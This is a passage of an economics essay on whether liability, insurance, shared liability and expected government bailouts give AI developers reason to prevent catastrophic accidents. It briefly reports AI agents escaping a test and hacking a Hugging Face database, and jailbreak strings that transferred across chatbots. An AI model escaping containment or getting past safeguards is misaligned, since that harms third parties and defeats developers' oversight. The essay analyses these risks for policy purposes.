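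Concern for reputation could explain both results, because an explosion makes the news and routine emissions mostly don't. If so, AI developers that worked together might try hard to prevent accidents that would make headlines but do much less about problems that outsiders never see.

The association made independent certification compulsory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. A lack of outside checks could still explain the programme's failures, because certification may be too weak a check. An inspector who can raise a company's premiums or call in a regulator has more power than one who can only withhold a certificate.

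### What AI developers share

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing and managing dangerous capabilities, and helps fund safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This could help with the unilateralist's curse if developers share what they find before they release a model. But unlike INPO, the Forum doesn't inspect its members and has no link to an insurer. Trout called it the possible "germ" of an INPO, but said it had a very long way to go.

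An organization like INPO would be harder to set up in AI than it was in nuclear power. US utilities mostly served separate areas under close regulation, so they had little to lose by showing each other their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The oil industry faced this problem when it considered its own version of INPO after Deepwater Horizon. The Oil & Gas Journal warned that cooperation between executives would raise more antitrust concerns than it had among utilities, and that companies would worry about exposing proprietary information.

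It isn't clear yet whether one AI developer's failure would damage the reputation of the others. BNN Bloomberg reported that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors still valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion the next month, according to Interfax-Ukraine, and they bought shares when Anthropic listed on the stock market. They apparently saw Character.AI's troubles as specific to that company. This is limited evidence, because Character.AI was small, its product was unusual, and investors had many other reasons to buy shares in the larger developers. No AI accident has yet done damage on the scale of the $10 billion example, so nobody knows whether customers would respond to one by leaving only the developer responsible or all of them.

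Customers can compare developers on everyday faults but not on the risk of a rare disaster, and Tirole's model suggests that they would judge that risk for developers as a group. But if customers thought one developer had been unusually careless, its rivals might gain business. The rivals would then have less reason to police it, but the careless developer would bear more of the loss itself.

Insurers may be the first to treat all developers alike. According to Barnett and King, one broker complained after Bhopal that underwriters were refusing anything to do with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. The generative AI exclusions that US insurers have filed since 2025 also apply no matter which company built the model, so a developer can't avoid them by being careful.

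### Making developers pay for one another

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the law should make the others cover the rest. This would give developers a direct financial stake in each other's safety. Riskier developers would owe larger shares. He models the scheme on the state funds that make American insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor.

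Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets causes the $10 billion accident, and four richer developers pay the other $9 billion, $2.25 billion each. The victims collect everything, but the small developer still has only $1 billion to lose, so it still spends nothing on care. Any improvement has to come from its rivals. With a 2% yearly chance of an accident, they expect to pay a total of $180 million a year. If they could get the small developer to spend $69 million on care, their expected payments would fall to $45 million, so they would save money even if they paid for the care themselves.

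But none of the four would do this alone, because the first million dollars of care would save each of them only $900,000. Each would wait for the others to act. Friedman expects developers to make safety agreements, share safety tools, or form mutuals as large American law firms have done. He suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to make this easier.

Trout doubts that shared liability would be enough to make firms cooperate. A 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act made nuclear operators share the cost of very large accidents, but they would pay only after an accident had happened, and they didn't form an effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island. Trout thinks a mandate that favours a mutual insurer would work better, partly because its members would start paying before a disaster.

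Shared liability could also create moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if its rivals had to pay. Friedman would limit this by making the developer at fault pay all it can before the others owe anything, so it would have as much to lose as it does now. He adds that any remaining moral hazard would give rivals more reason to watch each other, whereas victims currently bear the unpaid losses.

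He is less sure about letting the developer fail, because a less scrupulous company might buy its technology, or the failure might interrupt important safety work. He therefore considers making rivals pay sooner, for example above a fixed sum. But in the worked example, if rivals paid everything above $2 billion, even a rich, uninsured developer would stop spending on care.

Friedman proposes charging riskier developers more when another developer has an accident, and perhaps making the developer at fault repay its rivals over time. Repayment would restore some of that developer's stake in avoiding accidents. Charging riskier developers more would do less to encourage care, at least with the measures he suggests, which are computing power, model size and revenue from AI. All three measure a developer's size. A developer that put tighter barriers around its tests would owe as much as before,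 so a useful formula would need to include evidence of care, such as inspection results.

The proposal also depends on courts holding the first developer liable. If courts rarely do, as Friedman acknowledges, its rivals have little to fear. A big enough accident could leave those rivals short of money when they had to pay. In the example, each of the four rivals would owe $2.25 billion in damages on top of the $6 billion it had lost through reduced trust.

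## Expected government rescue and correlated failures

When neither a developer nor its rivals can pay for an accident, the government may step in. Expecting that help creates charity hazard, a term Raschky and Weck-Hannemann (2007), in *Charity Hazard*, apply to people at risk of natural disasters who skip insurance or other precautions because they count on public relief or private donations. After the 2002 floods, Germany and Austria each paid about half a billion euros in emergency relief. The US Senate approved almost $60 billion shortly after Hurricane Katrina. In some European countries where flood insurance was voluntary, only about 10% of people had it.

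### Why governments struggle to refuse

*The Samaritan's Dilemma*, by the economist James Buchanan (1975, reprinted in the *Independent Review* in 2025), describes the underlying problem. A Samaritan gives money to someone in need, hoping that the recipient will then find work, but the recipient takes the money and doesn't work. Refusing to give would probably change that, but the Samaritan would have to watch the recipient go hungry in the meantime, so the Samaritan keeps giving. In Buchanan's active version, the Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does. In the passive version, which is closer to disaster relief, the Samaritan would rather not help if the recipient makes an effort, but will help if the recipient doesn't.

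A government faces the same choice after an AI accident. Suppose the developer has a $100 million deductible and $2 billion of cover at a flat premium, so it owes another $7.9 billion after the $10 billion accident. Paying that would force it to close, and its closure would cost customers and the wider economy $12 billion. Once the accident has happened, the government can prevent that $12 billion loss by paying the smaller sum of $7.9 billion itself.

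Before the accident, refusing a rescue looks better. As before, a developer that expects no help spends $58 million a year on care and has a 0.63% chance of causing the accident. Its possible closure then costs everyone else an average of $75 million a year. A developer that is sure of rescue has only its deductible at stake, so it spends nothing on care. The chance of the accident rises to 2%, and the rescue costs taxpayers an average of $158 million a year. The government would therefore like to rule out a rescue in advance, but the developer won't believe it, because it can work out that a rescue would be cheaper than closure once the accident has happened.

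Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, Chari and Kehoe (2013) reach a similar result in a model where costly bankruptcies give managers a reason to perform well. A government that could bind itself would leave private contracts alone, but that policy is time-inconsistent.

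Buchanan called his answer strategic courage. According to ProMarket, he thought people had become too "soft" to accept pain now for a better result later, and that institutions such as constitutional rules could help. Elections make this courage harder. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann cite research by Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel, who found that US federal disaster spending was around $140 million higher in election years.

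A government that can't commit to refusing rescues could leave firms unsure whether it would save them. Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, argue that a bank regulator in this position can reduce moral hazard only by not revealing which kinds of bank it would save. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *An experimental study of charity hazard* (2019), people bought less flood insurance when government compensation was certain or had known odds, but not when the odds were unknown. A large AI developer with good lawyers and lobbyists might form a firmer view of its odds of rescue than the people in the experiment could.

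### Whom the government helps

A government could save a developer's owners, keep the business running under new owners, or pay the victims. These options have very different effects on how careful the developer is. The table uses the example of the uninsured company with $5 billion in assets that causes the $10 billion accident, and assumes that its owners know in advance what the government will do.

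| Government's response | Owners' loss | Yearly care | Yearly chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the company fail | $5 billion | $35 million | 1% |
| Pays all damages and leaves the owners in place | Nothing | zero | 2% |
| Pays all damages and takes 80% of the shares | $4 billion | $24 million | 1.25% |
| Takes over the company and leaves the owners with nothing | $5 billion | $35 million | 1% |
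| Pays victims the $5 billion the company can't | $5 billion | $35 million | 1% |
| Pays victims $8 billion, which cuts the company's bill to $2 billion | $2 billion | zero | 2% |

A government rescue weakens the incentive to take care most when it protects the owners, because they then have nothing to lose. Taking most of their shares in return restores much of that incentive.

A government takeover would keep hospitals and banks from suddenly losing the company's models, but the owners would lose as much as in an ordinary bankruptcy. Managers might still be less careful if they expected to keep their jobs. If lenders expected the government to repay them in full, they would have no reason to charge a careless developer higher interest. This would matter most if the developer borrowed heavily.

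Government relief for victims reduces what the owners stand to lose only if it also reduces what the company has to pay. If the company still owes full damages, or the government can reclaim the relief from the company, the owners lose as much as before. The first $5 billion of relief in the example also makes no difference to the owners, because it covers harm that the company couldn't have paid for.

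However, governments often protect companies when they compensate victims. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a fund that paid victims and their families about $7 billion. People who accepted the money had to give up the right to sue the airlines, and the same law capped the airlines' liability at the limits of their insurance. The airlines therefore owed less than they might have without the law.

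Expecting relief can also make potential victims less careful. A hospital that expects the government to pay for its wrecked systems has less reason to keep good backups or buy cyber insurance. Charity hazard originally meant this effect, which can occur even if the developer pays everything it owes.

### How much care an expected rescue removes

In the stake formula, q is the share of the uninsured bill that the developer expects the government to pay. A q of one half can mean that the government is certain to pay half the bill or that there is an even chance it will pay all of it. The table uses the earlier example of the developer that owes $7.9 billion beyond its deductible and insurance cover.

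| Share of the $7.9 billion the developer expects the government to pay | Stake | Yearly care | Yearly chance of accident | Government's average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 billion | $58 million | 0.63% | zero |
| 25% | $6 billion | $44 million | 0.83% | $16 million |
| 50% | $4.1 billion | $24 million | 1.2% | $49 million |
| 90% | $0.9 billion | zero | 2% | $142 million |

The developer stops spending on care once it expects the government to pay about 70% of the bill for an accident. The cost to taxpayers rises faster than the share they pay, because the developer spends less on care and an accident becomes more likely. Paying half the bill would cost taxpayers an average of $25 million a year if the developer kept spending $58 million on care, but the average is $49 million because the developer cuts back.

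A developer decides how much care to take based on the government help it expects. If it wrongly expects help, it takes too little care, and its victims may go unpaid. Reputation can offset part of this effect, because public money doesn't bring customers back. If the developer would also lose $3 billion in business after the accident, it would spend about $22 million a year on care even if it expected the government to pay 90% of the bill.

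An expected rescue can make a firm more careful. Lenders charge less when they expect the government to repay them, so the firm earns more and its owners have more to lose if it fails and the rescue doesn't come. Economists call the value of these future profits the firm's charter value or franchise value. In theory, this effect could be larger or smaller than moral hazard.

### Why failing together makes rescue more likely

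If one developer fails, its rivals can hire its engineers, buy its models and take on its customers, so the government doesn't need to rescue it. But if most developers fail at once, nobody is left with the skills and money to do that, and the government has a much stronger reason to rescue them.

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, base a model of banking on this difference. Two banks each choose which of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the survivor buys it cheaply and runs it well. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run them badly, so the regulator rescues both whenever that costs less than the resulting waste. A bank that lends to the same industry as its rival therefore gives up the chance to buy the rival cheaply but is more likely to be rescued.

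For example, two AI developers might each have a 2% yearly chance of an accident they can't pay for. The government would rescue them only if both failed in the same year, and a rescue would be worth $7.9 billion to each developer's owners. Taking over a failed rival would be worth $3 billion.

1. If their risks are independent, there is a 1.96% chance that only the rival fails and a 0.04% chance that both do. The developer gains an average of $59 million a year from the possible takeover and $3 million from the possible rescue, or $62 million in all.
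2. If they rely on the same safeguard, so that both fail or neither does, the chance of a joint failure is 2%. The possible takeover disappears, but the possible rescue is now worth $158 million a year.

Copying the rival's safeguard is worth an extra $96 million a year to the developer, even though it makes neither company safer and makes a joint failure fifty times as likely. In general, the developer gains by copying whenever the rescue is worth more to it than the takeover.

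The government could weaken this motive by taking shares in the developers it rescues. If it took 80% of each one, the rescue would be worth only $1.6 billion to the owners, and they would do better with a different safeguard. Acharya and Yorulmazer warn that a regulator can't always take that much, because owners left with a small share of the profits may run the rescued firm for their own benefit, which could be worse than closing it.

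In the model, a bank's incentive to copy others also depends on its size. A large bank prefers to differ from small ones because it can buy a small bank that fails. A small bank can't buy a large one, so it does better by copying it. Policies aimed only at the biggest companies could therefore miss the ones with the strongest motive to copy.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar conclusion without takeovers. Governments often help banks through economy-wide measures such as cutting interest rates. Part of the cost is the same however many banks need help, so the government acts only when many are in trouble. A bank will therefore probably get help only if it takes the same risk as the others. A cautious bank gives up profit in good years and gains little in bad ones, so each bank's gamble makes gambling more attractive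 to the others. Breaking large banks into smaller ones wouldn't help in this model, because the small banks could still take the same risk.

An emergency law capping AI developers' liability would also take Congress about the same time and political effort whether it covered one developer or all of them, but Congress would have more reason to pass it if all of them were in trouble.

Expecting a rescue can distort the kind of care a developer takes as well as the amount. Suppose a developer expects the government to pay 10% of its uninsured bill if it fails alone, and 90% if its rivals fail too. An accident caused by its own mistake would then cost it $7.2 billion, and one caused by a flaw they all share would cost it $0.9 billion. It would have eight times as much financial reason to prevent its own mistake, although the shared flaw could do far more harm.

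There is good evidence that governments treat joint bank failures differently from isolated ones, and Acharya and Yorulmazer review several of the studies. Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker found that in a sample of 104 bank failures in 24 countries, the authorities rescued 73 of the banks and liquidated 31. Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç found that governments in 21 emerging markets were slower to close or take over a large failing bank when the country's other banks were also weak.

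Evidence that banks copy each other to get rescued is much weaker. Before the 1982 debt crisis, smaller US banks followed 24 large ones in lending to developing countries, as the model predicts. But they may have done so because they trusted the larger banks' judgment or feared looking worse than their peers. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that no direct evidence links rescue policies to herding.

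### What AI developers could have in common

A shared flaw could cause failures at several developers at once. Developers build on many of the same open-source software libraries, and a hidden weakness in one could let agents escape several companies' test environments. Their models can share weaknesses too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that got past the safeguards of small open models, and the same strings worked on several commercial chatbots, though far less often on Anthropic's Claude.

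Several developers also depend on the same suppliers, such as Nvidia for chips and a few large companies for cloud computing. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which shows how far one supplier's mistake can spread. Most users recovered within hours or days, but a supplier's mistake that let AI agents escape could do more lasting damage.

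A shared technique could be harder to replace than a supplier. If every developer trained its agents to behave safely in much the same way, and the method stopped working above some level of ability, they might all discover this at about the same time. They would also find it hard to blame their failures on unrelated bad luck. A court that held one developer liable for relying on the method could expose the others to similar claims.

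Developers' failures can be correlated even if no developer is seeking a rescue. Developers share tools because the tools are cheap and good, and they copy methods that work. An expected rescue would affect close decisions, such as whether to pay for a second, independent safeguard that rivals don't have. Whether governments would rescue AI developers is a separate question.

### How banks respond to guarantees

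Most of the evidence on expected rescues concerns whom banks lend to and whether households buy insurance. Very little of it measures spending on accident prevention.

The clearest bank study examines a guarantee that ended for legal reasons, with no financial crisis to affect the results. German savings banks had government backing until July 2001, when the European Union ordered its removal as an unfair subsidy. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012 manuscript; article published in 2014) uses data on 452 of these banks and 87,702 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the banks dropped their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, rose by 7.7%, and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. The remaining borrowers paid interest rates 0.88 percentage points higher, even though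 they were safer. The changes were larger at banks that had gained more from the guarantee, and other German banks showed no such pattern.

The comparison group and the outside cause make this strong evidence that the guarantee had encouraged risky lending, but it applies only partly to AI developers. The guarantee protected the banks' creditors, and local governments owned the banks, so the study doesn't show how private shareholders respond when they expect to keep their own money. A bank can also reduce its risk by refusing a loan, whereas an AI developer may have to invent a safeguard that doesn't exist yet.

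Germany's larger regional banks, the Landesbanken, lost the same guarantee. Hainz and her co-authors found that after this the banks' credit ratings fell, their borrowing costs rose and they lost franchise value. In the version of the study published in 2014, they report that the banks then lent to riskier borrowers, and that the banks with the most value to lose did this most. This is what we would expect from the charter-value argument, and it is a reason not to assume that withdrawing public support always makes firms careful.

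Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, measured an outcome closer to an accident, namely whether a bank got into such trouble that it would have failed without help. They used records of all German bank rescues and forced mergers from 1995 to 2006. Banks in trouble are the ones that get rescued, so a simple comparison would make rescues look harmful even if they changed nobody's behaviour. To avoid this problem, they used regional political conditions that affected the chance of a rescue but, they argue, did not otherwise affect the risks a bank took. When a bank's expectation of rescue rose by two standard deviations, roughly the difference between a low and a high expectation, its chance of serious trouble rose from 6.6% to 9.4%.

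That is about two-fifths more trouble, a much smaller effect than the worked example would suggest for a large change in q. The money came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, not from taxpayers, and the result depends on the political conditions having no other effect on risk. The 2011 version also tests what supervisors could do to reduce the moral hazard. Acting directly against a bank's managers, such as by dismissing them, reduced it. Penalties reduced it less, and warnings did not reduce it. If AI companies are similar, a government that expected to rescue a developer could preserve some care by making clear that the developer's managers would lose their jobs.

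The US rescue of 2008 shows how a firm can look safer while taking more risk. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) put public money into more than 700 firms. In *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2014) used data on which banks had applied and found that those that received the money then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. They mostly did so within the broad categories that regulators use to measure risk, so their official capital ratios improved while their shares became more volatile. Slides on an early version of the study show that the banks' average beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the stock market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009.

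These banks changed their behaviour after receiving help, so the study is indirect evidence about firms that only hope for it. It also left out the largest banks, as Esade's *Risky business* points out. That article describes a later study by Del Viva and colleagues, which covers 1980 to 2014 and also concludes that bailouts encourage risk-taking. The gap between the official ratios and the real risk is the most useful finding for AI. If a safety rule counted red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, a developer could run the required number and still choose the easiest ones.

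### How households respond to disaster aid

Flood aid offers a more direct test of charity hazard, but the results conflict. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) combines US flood insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011 with records of federal grants and low-interest loans. Disaster grants go to places that have just had a disaster, which can itself change how much insurance people want, so the study uses statistical methods designed to separate the effect of the grants from that of the disaster. Average demand for cover fell by up to $6,000 for each extra $1,000 in a ZIP code's average grant, according to R Street's *Wharton study finds disaster aid displaces property insurance*, which describes an earlier version of the paper.

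The $6,000 fall was about 3% of the cover provided by the average federal flood policy, which was more than $200,000 at the end of the period. Households seem to have reduced their insurance slightly rather than abandoned it because they expected a grant.

By contrast, *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found that in counties that received federal payouts, the number of flood policies rose by 5.2% in the following year and their total insured value by 4.6%. A recent flood reminds people that they need insurance, and federal rules require many aid recipients to buy it. Either could hide a drop in demand caused by the expectation of aid, so the increase doesn't rule out charity hazard.

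Buying less insurance doesn't necessarily mean taking less care. A household that cancels its policy might still raise its boiler above the flood line, perhaps because it is now uninsured. The economists Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt came closer to measuring prevention in a study of 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They concluded that past foreign aid had reduced recipients' incentives to take protective measures, according to the Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally favours smaller government, but the finding is the economists' own. Among other differences from AI developers, countries that receive aid usually suffer the disasters they fail to prepare for, while a developer's agent may harm only strangers.

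### When the insurer needs rescuing

Insurers may also expect government help. In September 2008 the US government rescued AIG, then one of the largest insurers in the world. One of its units had sold banks around the world credit default swaps, which work much like insurance on debt. Many of the swaps covered securities backed by American mortgages. When the housing market fell, AIG had to hand over cash to many banks at once and ran out. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the total support on offer later reached about $182 billion.

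AIG's shareholders lost heavily despite the rescue. The government took a stake of just under 80%, and the shares lost more than 95% of their value during 2008. The banks that had bought protection from AIG did much better, because the rescue let AIG pay many of them in full. Farhi and Tirole cite AIG as an example of a firm that governments are tempted to save because of its complicated ties to large banks.

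AIG may not have expected help when it sold the swaps. It may simply have thought that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country. But the rescue gave insurers and their customers a reason to expect help in future. Customers who expect the government to stand behind an insurer have less reason to check whether it can pay, and may just buy from the cheapest one. The case for relying on insurers to make AI developers careful also assumes that insurers have their own money at risk, and an expected rescue reduces how much they stand to lose.

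The problem would be worst for shared flaws. An insurer that covers five AI developers for $2 billion each, for example, could lose up to $2 billion from an accident at one of them, and might well have to pay that itself. A flaw in software that all five use could cost it $10 billion, enough to threaten its survival and perhaps prompt a government rescue. If the insurer expects help only in the second case, it has good reason to inspect each developer's barriers but much less reason to find out which software they share.

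## Whether governments would rescue AI developers

The possibility of a government rescue makes developers less careful only if they have some reason to expect one. Trout thinks at least two conditions must hold for them to expect it. An AI disaster would have to be big enough to force the government into an emergency response, and the industry would have to seem so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up.

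### How bad the accident would have to be

Trout treats the size condition as met until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes experts warn about, such as AI agents shutting down critical infrastructure. Senior US officials take some of these dangers seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. In April 2026, he and the head of the Federal Reserve met bank chief executives about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

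Actual accidents have been much smaller. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent called this the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

A company that meets one of Trout's two conditions is less likely to meet the other. The $10 billion accident would bankrupt a start-up worth $6 billion, but the government could let a company of that size fail. Anthropic's failure would do more damage to the economy, but Anthropic could pay for that accident from its own reserves. It would need help only after a much larger accident, or one that happened when investors had stopped putting in money.

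A long run of lawsuits could also use up a rich developer's money. Insurers that specialise in AI think the biggest companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times. These insurers sell cover, so they benefit from high estimates. Claims that arrive over many years would give the government less reason to step in than a sudden disaster, because customers and investors would have time to adjust.

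### Whether the industry is too important to fail

Much of the US economy now depends on AI spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, though he thought other activity would have replaced part of that growth without it. Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion article based on reports of a draft prospectus. The prospectus Anthropic later published put its cloud agreements at around $450 billion. On either figure, Anthropic's suppliers would lose a great deal if it failed.

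The Financial Times estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI's data-centre partners were on course to borrow almost $100 billion for projects tied to the company. Shareholders are also exposed. AI-related shares fell worldwide in September 2026 after industry leaders called for slower development, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

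Customers also depend on a few models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the market for supplying language models to businesses. If one of their models failed, businesses that could switch to another within days would suffer less, but nobody has published a good measure of how many could.

The armed forces are also customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The sums are small for the companies, but the military could struggle to do without a model it had built into its planning. However, the government has also restrained developers on national security grounds. It delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and restricted access to Anthropic's top models before easing some limits, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a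 5% stake to the US government* (2026).

All this makes a stronger case for rescuing the industry than for rescuing any one developer. Albergotti (2025) argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail, because failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley. This is persuasive for a company whose rivals are healthy, but less so if several developers fail together and their suppliers can't repay their loans.

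### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

The public argument about AI bailouts runs together several kinds of help that affect care differently.

| Kind of help | Example | Direct effect on what the developer loses in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Support for financing | The government guarantees loans for data centres | None |
| Rescue after a market crash | The government lends to developers that investors have abandoned | None |
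| Relief from accident liability | The government caps damages or pays them for the developer | Reduces it |

Cheaper loans might let a developer build more and run more agents, but it would still owe the same damages if an agent escaped.

OpenAI's requests in 2025 were about financing. In October it asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It also asked for grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government support industries it needs for defence. Senator Elizabeth Warren describes both requests in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

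On November 5 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help pay for data centres. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her describing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". According to Storyboard18, the guarantee would have lowered borrowing costs and let OpenAI take on more debt against its equity. Friar withdrew the remark that night, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

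David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place, as Dataconomy (2025) reports. Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). Unnamed officials then said that a financial backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

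Sacks gave a good reason for not rescuing one developer, but it would not apply if all five were in trouble, which is when the theory of joint failures predicts a rescue. Warren was not reassured, and wrote that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have to step in.

Altman came closer to the subject of accidents in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, released the same week. Asked about insurance like that for nuclear power, he said he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI, though not to write insurance policies. He later explained that he meant catastrophes only a government could deal with, such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure. A government could contain such an attack and still make the developer pay, however. No other leading developer seems to have come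 as close to saying in public that it expects government help after an AI disaster.

### Liability in 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed a proposal to relieve AI developers directly of liability. Under Illinois bill SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for an AI catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. The developer would lose this protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published its safety plans. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

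If such a law covered the whole of the $10 billion accident, it would weaken the incentive to take care more than any rescue considered so far. A developer that met the conditions would owe nothing, not even its deductible, so if it had no reputation to protect, it would spend nothing on prevention. The threshold could also reward a developer for delaying its response to an accident. If its agent had done $900 million of damage, the developer would owe all of it, but once the damage passed $1 billion, it would owe nothing. The exception for recklessness would limit both effects, because a developer that took no precautions or deliberately let the damage grow might lose its protection, though lawyers would dispute how little care counts as reckless.

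The bill has not become law. The Illinois Senate sent it back to its assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. Experts had told Munis that it was unlikely to pass.

Federal officials have since spoken firmly against relief. On September 15 Bessent told a House committee that developers were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse, because the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build". FedScoop points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a much narrower waiver, covering certain conversations about safety. Pringle reports that Bessent said a week later that the government would not become a "liability shield".

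These promises concern exemptions granted in advance, and they are easy to make before a disaster. The law is also unclear about what developers would owe. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle whether the developer or the business using an agent should pay for what it does. An administration could therefore keep its promises about exemptions while courts still find developers not liable.

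Insurance industry officials have called for an explicit federal liability backstop, according to Hindustan Times, and CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. A backstop's effect on how careful developers are would depend on what they paid for it and how much of the loss they still had to bear.

### Government shares and campaigns against a bailout

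OpenAI has also discussed giving the government a 5% stake, which was worth about $43 billion when the idea became public in July 2026. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that Altman wanted every major US developer to contribute the same proportion to a public fund. He presented the plan as a way to share AI's profits, not as a rescue.

A stake could still make a rescue more likely, because the government would lose money if the company failed, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* warns. But a 5% holding would give the government a fairly weak financial motive. For its stake alone to justify paying the $7.9 billion uninsured bill from the earlier example, the rescue would have to preserve $158 billion of the company's value. A developer worth that much could usually raise $7.9 billion from private investors,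 except in a panic.

Campaigners on the left want politicians to rule out a bailout in advance. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, draw on the Great Recession to urge Democrats to refuse one. In November their organisation, the Revolving Door Project, asked Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Sherer gives a similar warning in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, published by the think tank Open Markets Institute. On the right, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government stakes would concentrate power in Washington.

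All of them have a financial collapse in mind. Opposition from both sides would make any rescue politically riskier, but a party that refused to save investors from bad bets might still vote to pay hospitals after an accident.

### What BP paid after Deepwater Horizon

A government might punish a developer after an accident instead of helping it. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. BP, which was in charge of the well, spent more than $14 billion on the response and clean-up. In 2016 a court approved a settlement of up to $20.8 billion with the federal government and five states, made up of:

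- $5.5 billion in civil penalties
- up to $8.8 billion for environmental damage
- up to $5.9 billion for state and local governments
- $600 million for other claims, including federal expenses that BP had not yet repaid.

By 2018 BP put its total cost from the spill at about $65 billion, including payments to businesses and individuals. That was over a third of the company's value before the spill. Trout concludes from a brief look at the case that public charity was quite limited, though BP relied on the government's emergency services and funds and later repaid the government.

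BP could deduct about $15 billion of the settlement from its taxable income, which saved it over $5 billion at the 35% tax rate of the time. This probably did little to weaken its incentive to take care, because companies can also deduct safety spending, so the tax system lowered the cost of preventing an accident as well as the cost of having one.

The example suggests that AI developers could be made to pay, but making BP pay was unusually easy. Investigators knew which well had leaked, federal law made BP responsible for the clean-up without proof of carelessness, and BP had enough money. A $75 million limit on some damages could have protected BP, but it agreed to pay more. An AI developer could be harder to identify and hold liable.

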